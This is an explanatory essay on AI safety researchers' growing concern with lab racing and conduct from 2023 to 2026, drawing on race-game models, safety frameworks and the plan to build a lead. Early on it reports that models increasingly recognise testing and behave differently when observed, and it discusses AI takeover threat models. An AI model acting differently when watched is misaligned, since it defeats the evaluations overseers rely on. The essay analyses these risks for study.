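# How AI safety researchers came to worry more about racing and lab conduct, 2023–2026

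## What it means to worry about conduct rather than difficulty

AI safety is the field that studies how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. Many of its researchers worry most that systems far more capable than today's could cause human extinction or an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control of the future against the wishes of humans. One reason for this worry is that making such systems safe may be too hard a technical problem to solve in time. The other is that the companies and governments in charge may not do what safety requires, even when they know how. After 2023, the conduct of companies and governments took up a growing share of what safety researchers wrote about and planned for. That change is easy to see in their writing, but it is much harder to tell whether their beliefs changed too, and which ones.

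Alignment is the technical problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when nobody can check its work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the evidence to which more than 100 experts contributed, defines alignment a little more broadly, as a system's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Unchecked work matters because a system might behave well only when observed. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and behave differently than in ordinary use.

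Researchers use "labs" to mean the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some of the people most worried about catastrophe work on the labs' safety teams, while others work at nonprofits or universities. Much of the argument takes place on forums such as LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where a post may get more discussion than a journal article. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a fair idea of the mix. Its interviewees included Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the academic David Krueger and Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development.

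Both kinds of worry already appear in the interviews, which ran from March 2023 to February 2024. Seven people accepted the story of takeover by a misaligned system to some degree, and two rejected it. Four stressed recklessness or lack of care at the companies. Krueger traced the whole danger to humanity's poor record on global coordination and compared it with climate change. These counts can't be used to rank the worries, because they show only who brought a subject up. The sample also lacks anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for thinking alignment is extremely hard, because nobody there was available for an interview.

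### Two kinds of pessimism

Technical pessimists expect alignment to be too hard to solve in time, even for developers who try seriously. Institutional pessimists expect that labs and governments will not take the safety measures that are available. One way to tell the two views apart is to ask how much of the fear would remain if careful people with time to spare ran every lab. Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, said in his interview that it was an open question whether a reasonably careful company would be enough to prevent a takeover. A technical pessimist thinks it would not be enough, while an institutional pessimist may think it would but doubt that the company will be careful.

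Bengio and colleagues make nearly the same distinction when they list what makes AI risk hard to manage. Some of their obstacles are gaps in science. The training objective a developer can write down captures only part of what the developer wants. Safety training may not carry over to unusual inputs, such as a request in a language that is rare in the training data. Nobody can yet reliably trace why a model gave a particular answer, or quantify the chance that it will cause a particular kind of harm. Other obstacles are incentives. A lab that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival, and much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who are neither its customers nor its owners. Countries face the same choice between speed and safety when they suspect that others are not holding back. Better science would not remove these incentives, which persist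 even where the evidence of danger is good. Secrecy does not fit neatly into either group, because developers know about safety problems from training that outsiders mostly do not.

The labs' safety frameworks show how closely worries about conduct and difficulty can be tied together. A safety framework is a lab's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. At least 12 companies had a framework by late 2025, more than double the earlier number, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025).

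Most frameworks rest on if-then commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) that if a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay deployment or further development until it does. In his example, a model could advise a malicious user well enough to give that person a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The developer may then offer the model only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to get the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

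Such a commitment can fail for technical reasons. The tests may miss the capability, or the protection may not exist yet. Karnofsky noted in 2024 that nobody knew how to make models refuse harmful requests reliably without making them refuse nearly everything. It can also fail because a lab sees an alarming test result and carries on anyway. Keeping the commitment is easy when good protections are easy to put in place, but much harder once the only way to keep it is to stop work. A hard alignment problem therefore makes good conduct harder, so a researcher who becomes more pessimistic about the science has some reason to become more pessimistic about the labs as well.

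In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith draws a broader version of the distinction. He calls the technical facts, which nobody controls, the "problem profile". A civilisation's "competence profile" is the range of problem profiles on which it would avoid disaster. Competence here includes skill as well as conduct: progress on safety techniques, the ability to judge how risky a given step is, and the restraint not to take steps that are too risky. He pictures an expedition into a dark cave where patches of slime give off poison gas when touched. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime safely and a weak flashlight to find it with, and they need the patience to wait until the way is clear. Technical pessimists doubt that the lamp will work well enough, while institutional pessimists mostly doubt that the explorers will wait, particularly if a rival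 party has entered the cave.

### How a steady total can hide two changes

Carlsmith also supplies the arithmetic that joins the two sides. The chance of avoiding failure is the chance of facing a given version of the technical problem, times the chance of coping with that version, added up over all the versions. The same kind of sum works over levels of developer care:

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \sum_{c} P(c) \times P(\text{failure} \mid c)$$

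Here $c$ is how much care goes into the system that decides the outcome, $P(c)$ is the chance of that level of care, and $P(\text{failure} \mid c)$ is the chance of catastrophe at that level. An institutional pessimist assigns high probability to low levels of care. A technical pessimist assigns high probabilities to failure, and the figure for careful developers is the most informative because carelessness can't explain it.

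How careful a developer is depends on more than its character. A comment on the forum post *Three pillars for avoiding AGI catastrophe* lists safety-conscious deployment decisions separately from coordination between potential deployers (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people at nearly all mental work). A well-meaning lab can end up rushing because its rivals are close behind. Race dynamics is the usual name for this pressure to trade safety for speed because others might.

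Now take a researcher who holds the following views at two dates. All the numbers are invented.

| Level of care | Earlier: chance of this level | Earlier: chance of failure at this level | Later: chance of this level | Later: chance of failure at this level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 40% | 5% | 10% | 3% |
| Rushed | 40% | 25% | 40% | 15% |
| Careless | 20% | 60% | 50% | 40% |

The earlier total is 0.40 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.25 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 24%. The later total is 0.10 × 0.03 + 0.40 × 0.15 + 0.50 × 0.40, or about 26%. If asked only for a probability of doom, the researcher would say "about a quarter" both times, which would hide two changes. The chance of failure fell by a third or more in every case, while the chance of a careless developer rose from one in five to one in two. Careless developers account for half of the earlier total and three quarters of the later one.

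Changing one set of beliefs at a time reveals shifts that the total doesn't show. If only the technical views had changed, the total would have dropped to 15.2%, and if only the view of developers had changed, it would have risen to 40.5%. The number of points added by the gloomier view of developers depends on which changes first. It is 16.5 if that view changes first and about 11 if the technical views do, because carelessness does less damage when the problem is easier.

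A headline probability therefore cannot show which worry grew. Many of the people in *Big Picture AI Safety* had little confidence in their own figures, and many complained that the question was unhelpful. Estimates broken down by circumstances are more useful. For example, Greenblatt's *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) puts the risk of takeover anywhere from 7% to 75%, depending on political will, meaning how much cost and delay labs and governments will accept to reduce the risk.

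Even in the broken-down figures, a low chance of failure for careful developers can be consistent with alignment being hard. A careful developer that cannot solve the problem may decide not to build the system, which Carlsmith calls "costly non-failure" because humanity would give up some of the benefits of AI. Two researchers could therefore both write 3% in the top row of the table, one expecting careful labs to succeed and the other expecting them to stop.

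### Three readings of the shift

The change after 2023 can be read in three ways. Technical pessimism may have fallen, with researchers coming to think alignment more manageable and turning their attention to the labs' conduct because it was most of what they still feared. Technical pessimism may instead have held steady while researchers wrote more about labs and governments. Or researchers may have come to expect worse conduct than before, adding institutional pessimism to the worry they already had. The first two readings are incompatible, but the third could be true alongside either. The invented researcher became less pessimistic about the technical problem and more pessimistic about institutions.

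The best evidence on whether technical pessimism fell would come from asking the same people, at two dates, how likely catastrophe is if the developer is careful. Lower answers at the later date would suggest that it fell, especially if people could name the result that changed their minds. Alex Turner, one of the early optimists, argued in his interview that the old takeover story no longer fitted the facts, because language models usually understand what a request means and don't take it too literally. If many former pessimists had adopted that position by 2026, it would be strong evidence of a fall. Unchanged answers would suggest that technical pessimism held steady. A list of unsolved problems in 2026 that closely resembled the 2023 list would be weaker evidence of the same thing.

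If researchers had grown more pessimistic about institutions, there would be other signs of it. They would give lower odds than before that a developer will be careful, say that a decision by a lab or government had surprised them, or make plans that assume less care and less time. Surprise is the most informative of these signs, because someone who always expected the labs to behave badly has no reason to change their view when the labs do so, however much they then write about it.

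How much researchers write about an outcome is poor evidence for any of the three. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, spent most of a year on a scenario it considers unlikely, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The group announced *AI 2040* as "a recommendation, not a prediction", and its authors give the plan a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, according to TIMEWELL's *AI 2040 forecast explained* (2026).

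People also write about what they think they can change, or what others have neglected. If nature sets the difficulty of alignment, as Carlsmith says, then persuading a lab to be more careful may look like a better use of time, whatever the odds. In his forum post *A playbook for AI risk reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky lists standards and monitoring, careful AI projects and information security alongside alignment research, and says that standards and security seemed to get little emphasis from people working on existential risk. That gives people a reason to write more about these topics without changing their minds about how labs will behave.

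People can want to restrain the labs without distrusting them. In the *Big Picture* interviews, Ben Cottier wanted to buy time because he was not optimistic about finding good alignment strategies soon. MIRI's leadership, as Carlsmith understands it, wants a global pause first and then better human minds to work on the problem. Technical pessimism is enough to motivate either position, so an essay in favour of a pause is evidence of institutional pessimism only if its author gives the conduct of labs or governments as the reason.

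## Models of how racing lowers safety

The theory behind institutional pessimism was worked out ten years before that pessimism became so common in safety researchers' writing. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) showed how developers who all want to avoid a disaster can still run a high risk of one because each fears finishing second. A journal version followed in 2016, and several later models of AI racing extend or challenge the original model.

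### A race with one winner

In the model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team draws a capability c at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

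A safe success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team values a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. The parameter µ sets how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping all precautions adds one point to a team's score, which is often decisive if teams' capabilities differ by a few tenths of a point but nearly useless if they differ by ten points.

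A team that takes full care (s = 1) and wins is certain to succeed, so all the danger in the model comes from the teams' choices and none from the technical difficulty of making AI safe.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when researchers knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build or which approach would work. In the Nash equilibrium, where no team can gain by changing only its own choice, all n teams pick the same safety level s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

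Now let one team shave its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains seε/µ. It also pays a price, because it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases its AI is now more likely to fail by ε. That costs ε/n. In equilibrium the two amounts are equal:

$$\frac{se\,\varepsilon}{\mu} = \frac{\varepsilon}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

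If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose total safety. For two teams with e = 1 and µ = 1.5, it gives s = 0.75, which means a 25% chance of disaster.

Next, suppose each team knows its own capability x but not its rivals'. The same balancing of gain and loss gives

$$s(x) = \frac{x}{en - e + 1}$$

which for two teams at full enmity is half of x. Weak teams take the biggest risks. A little extra speed raises their small chance of winning by a large proportion, and lower safety costs them little because they seldom win. Strong teams don't make up for this. The strongest possible team, with x = 1.5, picks 0.75, which is what everyone picked in ignorance, and every other team picks less. The winner's capability is 1.0 on average, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

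If every team knows every capability, the only capability difference that matters is the gap Δ between the top two. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e), where e is the level of enmity between teams. The second team therefore holds back as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a leader with capability 1.4 whose rival is at 1.3 picks a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster. If the gap were 1 or more, the leader could take every precaution and still win, which is the appeal of plans to build a lead and use it for safety.

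Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the overall risk. For the values of µ in the table below, the formulas are:

$$\text{private: } 1-\frac{\mu n}{(n+1)(en-e+1)} \qquad \text{public: } 1-\frac{\mu}{e(n+1)}+\frac{(\mu-e)^{n+1}}{e(n+1)\mu^{n}}$$

| Chance of disaster at µ = 1.5 | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
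| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Enmity raises the risk because it makes winning worth more. Extra rivals raise it because a team's own carelessness hurts it only when it wins. With five teams, that happens one time in five, so each team has less reason to be careful. Information raises the risk when teams learn that they are weak or that a rival is right behind them, because these teams have the most to gain from cutting corners.

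There are exceptions. In the bottom row, public information is slightly safer than private, which can happen when both enmity and µ are low. Extra rivals can also reduce the risk when teams know only their own capability and µ is high, because only weak teams take risks and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and about 1.3% for five.

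Based on these results, Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between groups, merging projects, and steering research towards approaches where cutting corners gains little. They also noted that secrecy sometimes lowers the risk but makes it harder for teams to trust one another.

### Other accounts from before 2023

Bostrom also described the problem without the mathematics in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 28*, a post from an online reading guide to the book, he argued that if several projects are close to building AI and the first to succeed will gain a great deal, all of them may sacrifice safety to improve their chances of winning.

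Analysts had mostly sorted the dangers of AI into deliberate misuse and accidents. In *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), written for policy readers, Zwetsloot and Dafoe added a "structural" perspective, which covers how a technology changes the situation people act in. A new technology might force a choice between a system's safety and its performance, or make competition look winner-take-all. On this view, a disaster can happen without anyone intending harm or making a mistake. In the same year, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated responsible development as a problem of cooperation between competitors in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*.

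*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that must decide whether to deploy a technology before learning how to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the state that is behind is not very capable, that state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If hostility is high, it may use the technology while still behind.

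By the end of 2022, readers of this literature had reason to expect labs to cut corners under competitive pressure, but they couldn't tell from it how strong that pressure would be.

### Luck and the number of firms

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. Their two states compete with net performance k, meaning capability minus safety, and state i wins with probability

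$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

Here e is the mathematical constant and m is the decisiveness of the race. At m = 0 the race is a coin toss. At m = 6 a state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time, and as m grows without limit the model approaches the 2013 one.

More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because giving up safety raises the chance of winning by more. When states learn a rival's capability, those that are far apart feel less pressure to cut safety, while those that are close drop their precautions. The second effect is larger only if the race is decisive and enmity is high. In the case that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is the more dangerous kind when decisiveness (m) is above 6 and the safer kind when it is below 6. Knowing neither side's strength is never more dangerous than knowing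 only one's own.

The paper illustrates the harm of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. The Soviet Union boasted about its intercontinental missiles without showing them, and the US Air Force privately concluded that the United States was far behind. The United States built missiles quickly, and by the time it discovered its mistake in 1961, it had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. This case and the paper's three others were chosen to fit the model, so they illustrate the argument but don't test it.

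One of their extensions may resemble AI development more closely than the basic race does. In it, the loser's precautions also affect the risk, as they would if every test carried some danger, so each side relies partly on the other's care. With full enmity, no information and equal contributions to safety from both sides, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, unless competitive pressure is so low that both would be fully safe anyway.

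*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) focuses on the number of firms. In its model, each firm divides scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, which makes disaster more likely when AGI arrives. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the number of firms is above or below that critical number. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public competitor would each help in some of these situations.

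### When the danger itself slows the race

Teams in the 2013 model choose once and can't react to one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms observe each other and can change speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Safety advances at a fixed speed g, below the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety, both firms face a constant risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

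The outcome depends on what Fudenberg and Koh call the effective hazard, a measure of how much this threat reduces the value of racing. They compare racing at full speed with "pacing", in which the leading firm lets its rival and safety catch up, and both firms then advance only as fast as safety does.

| Effective hazard | What the firms do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | They race, and permanent pacing is impossible |
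| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing are both possible |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is possible, and racing regardless of the danger is not |

There are two limits because a firm loses less when both firms slow down than when it slows down alone. If both slow down, each gives up its own growth but doesn't face its rival's, for a net loss of α − β per unit of capability. A firm that slows down while its rival races loses the full α. Between the limits, both firms would be better off if both slowed down, but neither would be better off slowing down alone. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with about 1.5% less than if it had raced, which is still enough to make it race.

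"Low" hazard here means low compared with the profits from growth. Firms that race forever under a constant hazard will eventually face disaster, however small the hazard is. Pacing also fails if safety has fallen too far behind, because the leader would lose too much by waiting for it to catch up and so keeps racing.

*The Suicide Region*, a model by Tan, reaches a much bleaker conclusion. In it, two countries decide when to deploy AGI, and a catastrophe would hurt both, whichever caused it. Each country expects the same harm from a catastrophe whether it goes first or is beaten, so that harm doesn't affect its choice between the two. Both deploy early even though they expect to end up worse off, and smaller disasters along the way don't stop them. The two models seem to disagree because they make different assumptions about whether holding back makes anyone safer. If the rival will build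 the system regardless, the danger is the same either way and gives no reason to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a pause by the leader reduces the danger, and a rival that values its own survival may respond by slowing down too.

A difficult alignment problem makes promises harder for labs to keep, as the example of if-then commitments showed. But if Fudenberg and Koh are right, it can also make labs behave better, provided they all recognise the danger and can see what the others are doing. Outsiders would then have reason to expect worse conduct if the labs were optimistic about alignment.

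Firms have trouble seeing what their rivals are doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't observe it. At intermediate levels of hazard, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is short enough. A firm that cheats for L units of time builds a lead of L(1 − g) before its rival notices, and retaliation can't take that lead away. Information makes the race safer here, unlike in the 2013 model, because each firm can make its restraint conditional on the other's. The teams in the 2013 model could use information only to judge how much risk to take.

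### How much of the incentive is the prize

A lab in a race has two reasons to go faster than the industry as a whole would like. It may win commercial leadership, and it bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure both.

In Gan's model, three labs go through a period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. The main numbers come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, in which the period lasts 18 months at full speed and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A shared rule set to maximise the labs' joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%. If the rule could delay the end of the period by at most a year, the chance would still be 47%.

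The labs race because of what each demands in return for waiting. Gan measures this as the cut in cumulative hazard that would make a lab accept one more month of delay. For N labs it is

$$Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

where r is the monthly discount rate, π is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain, and κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning it. With three labs the total is about 8.3 percentage points of hazard a month. Impatience accounts for 0.25 of that, the labs' neglect of the danger they impose on one another for 0.5, and the contest for 7.5. A common rule would accept the delay for 0.25.

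The share of the improvement attributed to ending the contest for the prize depends on which incentive Gan removes first. Removing only the contest lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement that a common rule would bring. Making each lab count all the danger from its own research, while leaving the contest in place, lowers the chance to 33%, which leaves only 39% of the improvement to the contest. The two shares average 65%, but the average falls to 44% if full-speed development carries a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

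The size of the contest is also partly an assumption. Gan set κ so that the three labs would choose to spend half their computing power on making models more capable, the calculation's starting point. The figure for the contest is large because the model would not otherwise produce racing at that speed, not because Gan measured how real labs think.

Other results depend less on how Gan divides the blame. If only one lab adopts the slow pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for capability research from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would bring if it bound every lab. Raising the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because the labs respond by racing harder. For the same reason, Gan expects little from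 the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but lets the companies set their own pace.

In this model, however, complete openness would slow the labs to the coordinated pace. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full effect of its research on the shared danger. In practice, labs publish more slowly and less completely, and their findings also reach foreign rivals, whom Gan leaves out.

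### Putting people in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put paid volunteers in a race of this kind. Each volunteer played a company competing with one other. In every round, each chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 points.

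Players who won or tied risked a setback that would wipe out their earnings. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers recruited 471 people online and based their main analysis on 338 of them, in 172 pairs, who made 2,888 decisions after the first round.

The researchers had registered two main predictions in advance, and the results supported neither. People facing a maximum risk of 90% chose Unsafe about as often as people facing 60%, and scores on a separate test of willingness to gamble didn't predict who would choose Unsafe. The findings about competition come from analyses the researchers devised after seeing these results.

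The clearest result concerns imitation. In the fullest analysis, if a player had chosen Safe in the previous round and the race was about level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the rival had just chosen Unsafe (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002). The evidence is weaker in the type of analysis the researchers had planned beforehand, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. There the coefficient drops to 0.28 and narrowly misses the usual standard of significance (p = 0.057).

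The evidence is weaker for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, and the results don't support a statement that strong. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third (coefficient −0.296 per step ahead, p = 0.048). The effect loses significance if the analysis leaves out each player's first choice (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again than those behind.

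Every volunteer had a rival, so the experiment also can't show that people take fewer risks without one. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the fear about AI is that one developer's gamble would harm everyone. The experiment does offer some evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness by becoming reckless themselves, even when they may lose their own winnings.

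In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game, with up to five players in a race. The seven systems behaved very differently, and adding competitors did not steadily increase unsafe play. Some could state the rules but lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated the payoffs, so their choices are a poor guide to what companies would do.

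### What the models take for granted

In the models of Armstrong, Fudenberg and Gan, all racers know and agree on how dangerous their choices are, but real labs can't calculate the chance that a given shortcut will cause a disaster. A lab that thinks the danger is slight will act like a firm in the racing-only part of Fudenberg and Koh's table, whatever the true danger. Disagreement about the danger could make matters worse, because a lab that considers itself more careful than its rivals has an extra reason to beat them and may cut corners to do so.

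The models also treat each lab as one decision-maker with one set of aims. In practice, safety staff, executives and investors may want different amounts of caution. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits, and they note that restraint would be easier for firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else. Some lab leaders may well care about that harm, in which case the model would be too pessimistic about them.

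The models also differ in how they treat the trade-off between safety and speed. In the 2013 model, each unit of added safety reduces speed by the same amount, but some safety work may help a lab commercially, for instance by making a model follow instructions more reliably. Fudenberg and Koh instead assume that safety improves at a rate no firm can change, so firms can wait for safety research but can't pay for more of it.

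Assuming a single winner is also a simplification, because several labs can sell AI models at the same time. This makes second place less damaging to a lab's business, which should reduce the incentive to cut corners. But it also exposes the public to every lab's mistakes, not only the leader's, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this weakens each racer's incentive to be careful.

Enmity may be the hardest of these quantities to estimate, because it depends on how bad a lab's leaders think it would be for someone else to get there first. They might consider a rival's success a lost business opportunity, or nearly as bad as a disaster. When two teams know nothing about who is ahead, increasing enmity from e = 0.5 to e = 1 raises the risk from zero to 25%.

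## The plan to build a lead and spend it on safety

In the 2013 race model, a leader that is far enough ahead can take every precaution and still win. Around 2023, many people who feared a catastrophe from AI hoped for something similar in practice. A careful lab would get ahead, slow down when its systems became dangerous, and use its lead (the time by which it was ahead of the next developer) to make them safe. One lab could carry out this plan without a law or treaty, if it was both careful and fast.

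### Who made the case

OpenAI adopted a version of the idea in its 2018 Charter, for the case where another developer was ahead. It was worried about AGI development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". So if a project that shared its values and cared about safety came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

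In the terms of the 2013 model, a lab that kept this promise would have no enmity towards a careful rival, and so no reason to cut corners to beat it. But OpenAI would decide for itself which rivals were careful enough. It also said in the Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because advocating for policy and safety alone would not be enough.

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), OpenAI still cited the clause as part of a structure that gave it good incentives. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) set out five principles for OpenAI but didn't promise that it would step aside. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer make way for a safer competitor. Altman did expect periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious safety problems before going further. This is broader than the old clause in that it also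 covers times when OpenAI is in the lead. However, he didn't specify what would trigger such cooperation or commit OpenAI to giving up anything to a rival. He promised to be open about when and why the principles change, but didn't mention the clause.

Karnofsky argued in 2023 for what he called successful but careful AI projects. If such a lab were several months ahead, it could use its first roughly human-level systems to do huge amounts of alignment research. If that failed, the same systems might help demonstrate the danger convincingly to other people. He considered helping AI labs the trickiest item on his list, with the most potential for harm. He also disclosed that his wife was president of Anthropic and owned equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI.

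Anthropic gave a somewhat different reason in its 2023 statement on AI safety. Some serious problems might appear only in very capable models, so researchers would need such models to study them. That is a reason to stay near the front, though not necessarily to be first.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, applied the plan to countries in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He argued that a comfortable American lead over China would leave room to slow down for safety at the most dangerous stage, while a lead of a month or two would force the United States to race through that stage. Anthropic made a related case in 2026. It said the United States and its allies might be able to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead would help efforts to engage Chinese experts on AI safety.

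### One more racer

One objection to this plan is that founding a lab to win the race carefully adds another competitor. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't want Google to control the technology. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Elon Musk, one of OpenAI's founders, started xAI in 2023.

In the 2013 model, a newcomer can make disaster more likely. If the leader has a capability of 1.4 and the next team 1.0, with full enmity and all capabilities public, the leader picks a safety level of 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If a new team enters at 1.3, the leader cuts its safety to 0.1 and the chance rises to 90%. A newcomer at 1.5 would take the lead, but by only 0.1, so the risk would again be 90%. Only a newcomer above 1.8 would make the race safer than before. However, all the teams in this model have the same motives, whereas the founders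 of careful labs are counting on being different from the people they overtake.

Karnofsky replied that one more lab wouldn't necessarily speed up AI by much. In his view, most of the people pushing the technology forward didn't believe in existential risk or didn't care about it, so they wouldn't slow down just because more careful people stayed out. This is a fair answer to the worry about speed, but it doesn't address the worry that a narrower gap between the leading developers can make them less careful even if AGI arrives no sooner.

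### What the plan needs

The plan requires the leading lab to be careful, and outsiders have few ways to check whether it is. Karnofsky admitted that it was hard to get a reliable signal from a lab's leaders that they would not do enormous harm.

A careful leader still needs enough time. Karnofsky had several months in mind, and Carl Shulman suggested to him that an extra 3, 6 or 12 months might be enough to get alignment to work. Greenblatt later estimated how much lead a developer might be able to use in practice. These figures depend on how hard the technical problem is. A six-month lead would be too short if alignment took ten years, so people who accepted the plan were usually not the most pessimistic about it.

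The leader also has to know that it is ahead. A lab can test its rivals' products but not the models they are still training. If it wrongly believes that a rival is close, it can end up rushing, as happened in the missile race of the 1950s.

The lead also depends on security, because anyone who steals the weights has the leader's model at once. Through distillation, a rival can also train its own model on the answers of a better one, which requires only access to the product. In 2023 Karnofsky thought that security was poor but that labs could probably make theft by a state difficult and unreliable. Citing a 2024 study by the research institute RAND, Parrack (2026) judged in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the labs were still not on track to protect themselves against a state.

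Finally, the leader has to slow down when its technology is most valuable. Karnofsky observed that until AI systems are dangerous enough to threaten everyone, there is nearly always an argument for moving fast and raising money now to have influence later. A lab that intends to slow down may therefore behave for years like a lab with no such intention.

If each of these five conditions had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time. But the conditions are connected, because a longer lead makes it easier to be careful and to slow down. The plan therefore depends heavily on the size of the lead.

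### How far ahead the leaders are

For about a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, no other lab clearly matched it. In February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came out within two weeks of each other and were nearly equal in strength. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks, the three models were within 1.4 points of each other, less than the uncertainty in any one of their scores. Meta released a model in April that scored just below them. Judging by released models, no lab had a large enough lead over its nearest rival to base a plan on.

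There are also more developers just behind the leaders. In Epoch's data to May 2026, the Chinese companies Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.AI all had models within ten points of the top score. In November 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at the frontier of open-weight AI (models whose weights anyone can download). Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China.

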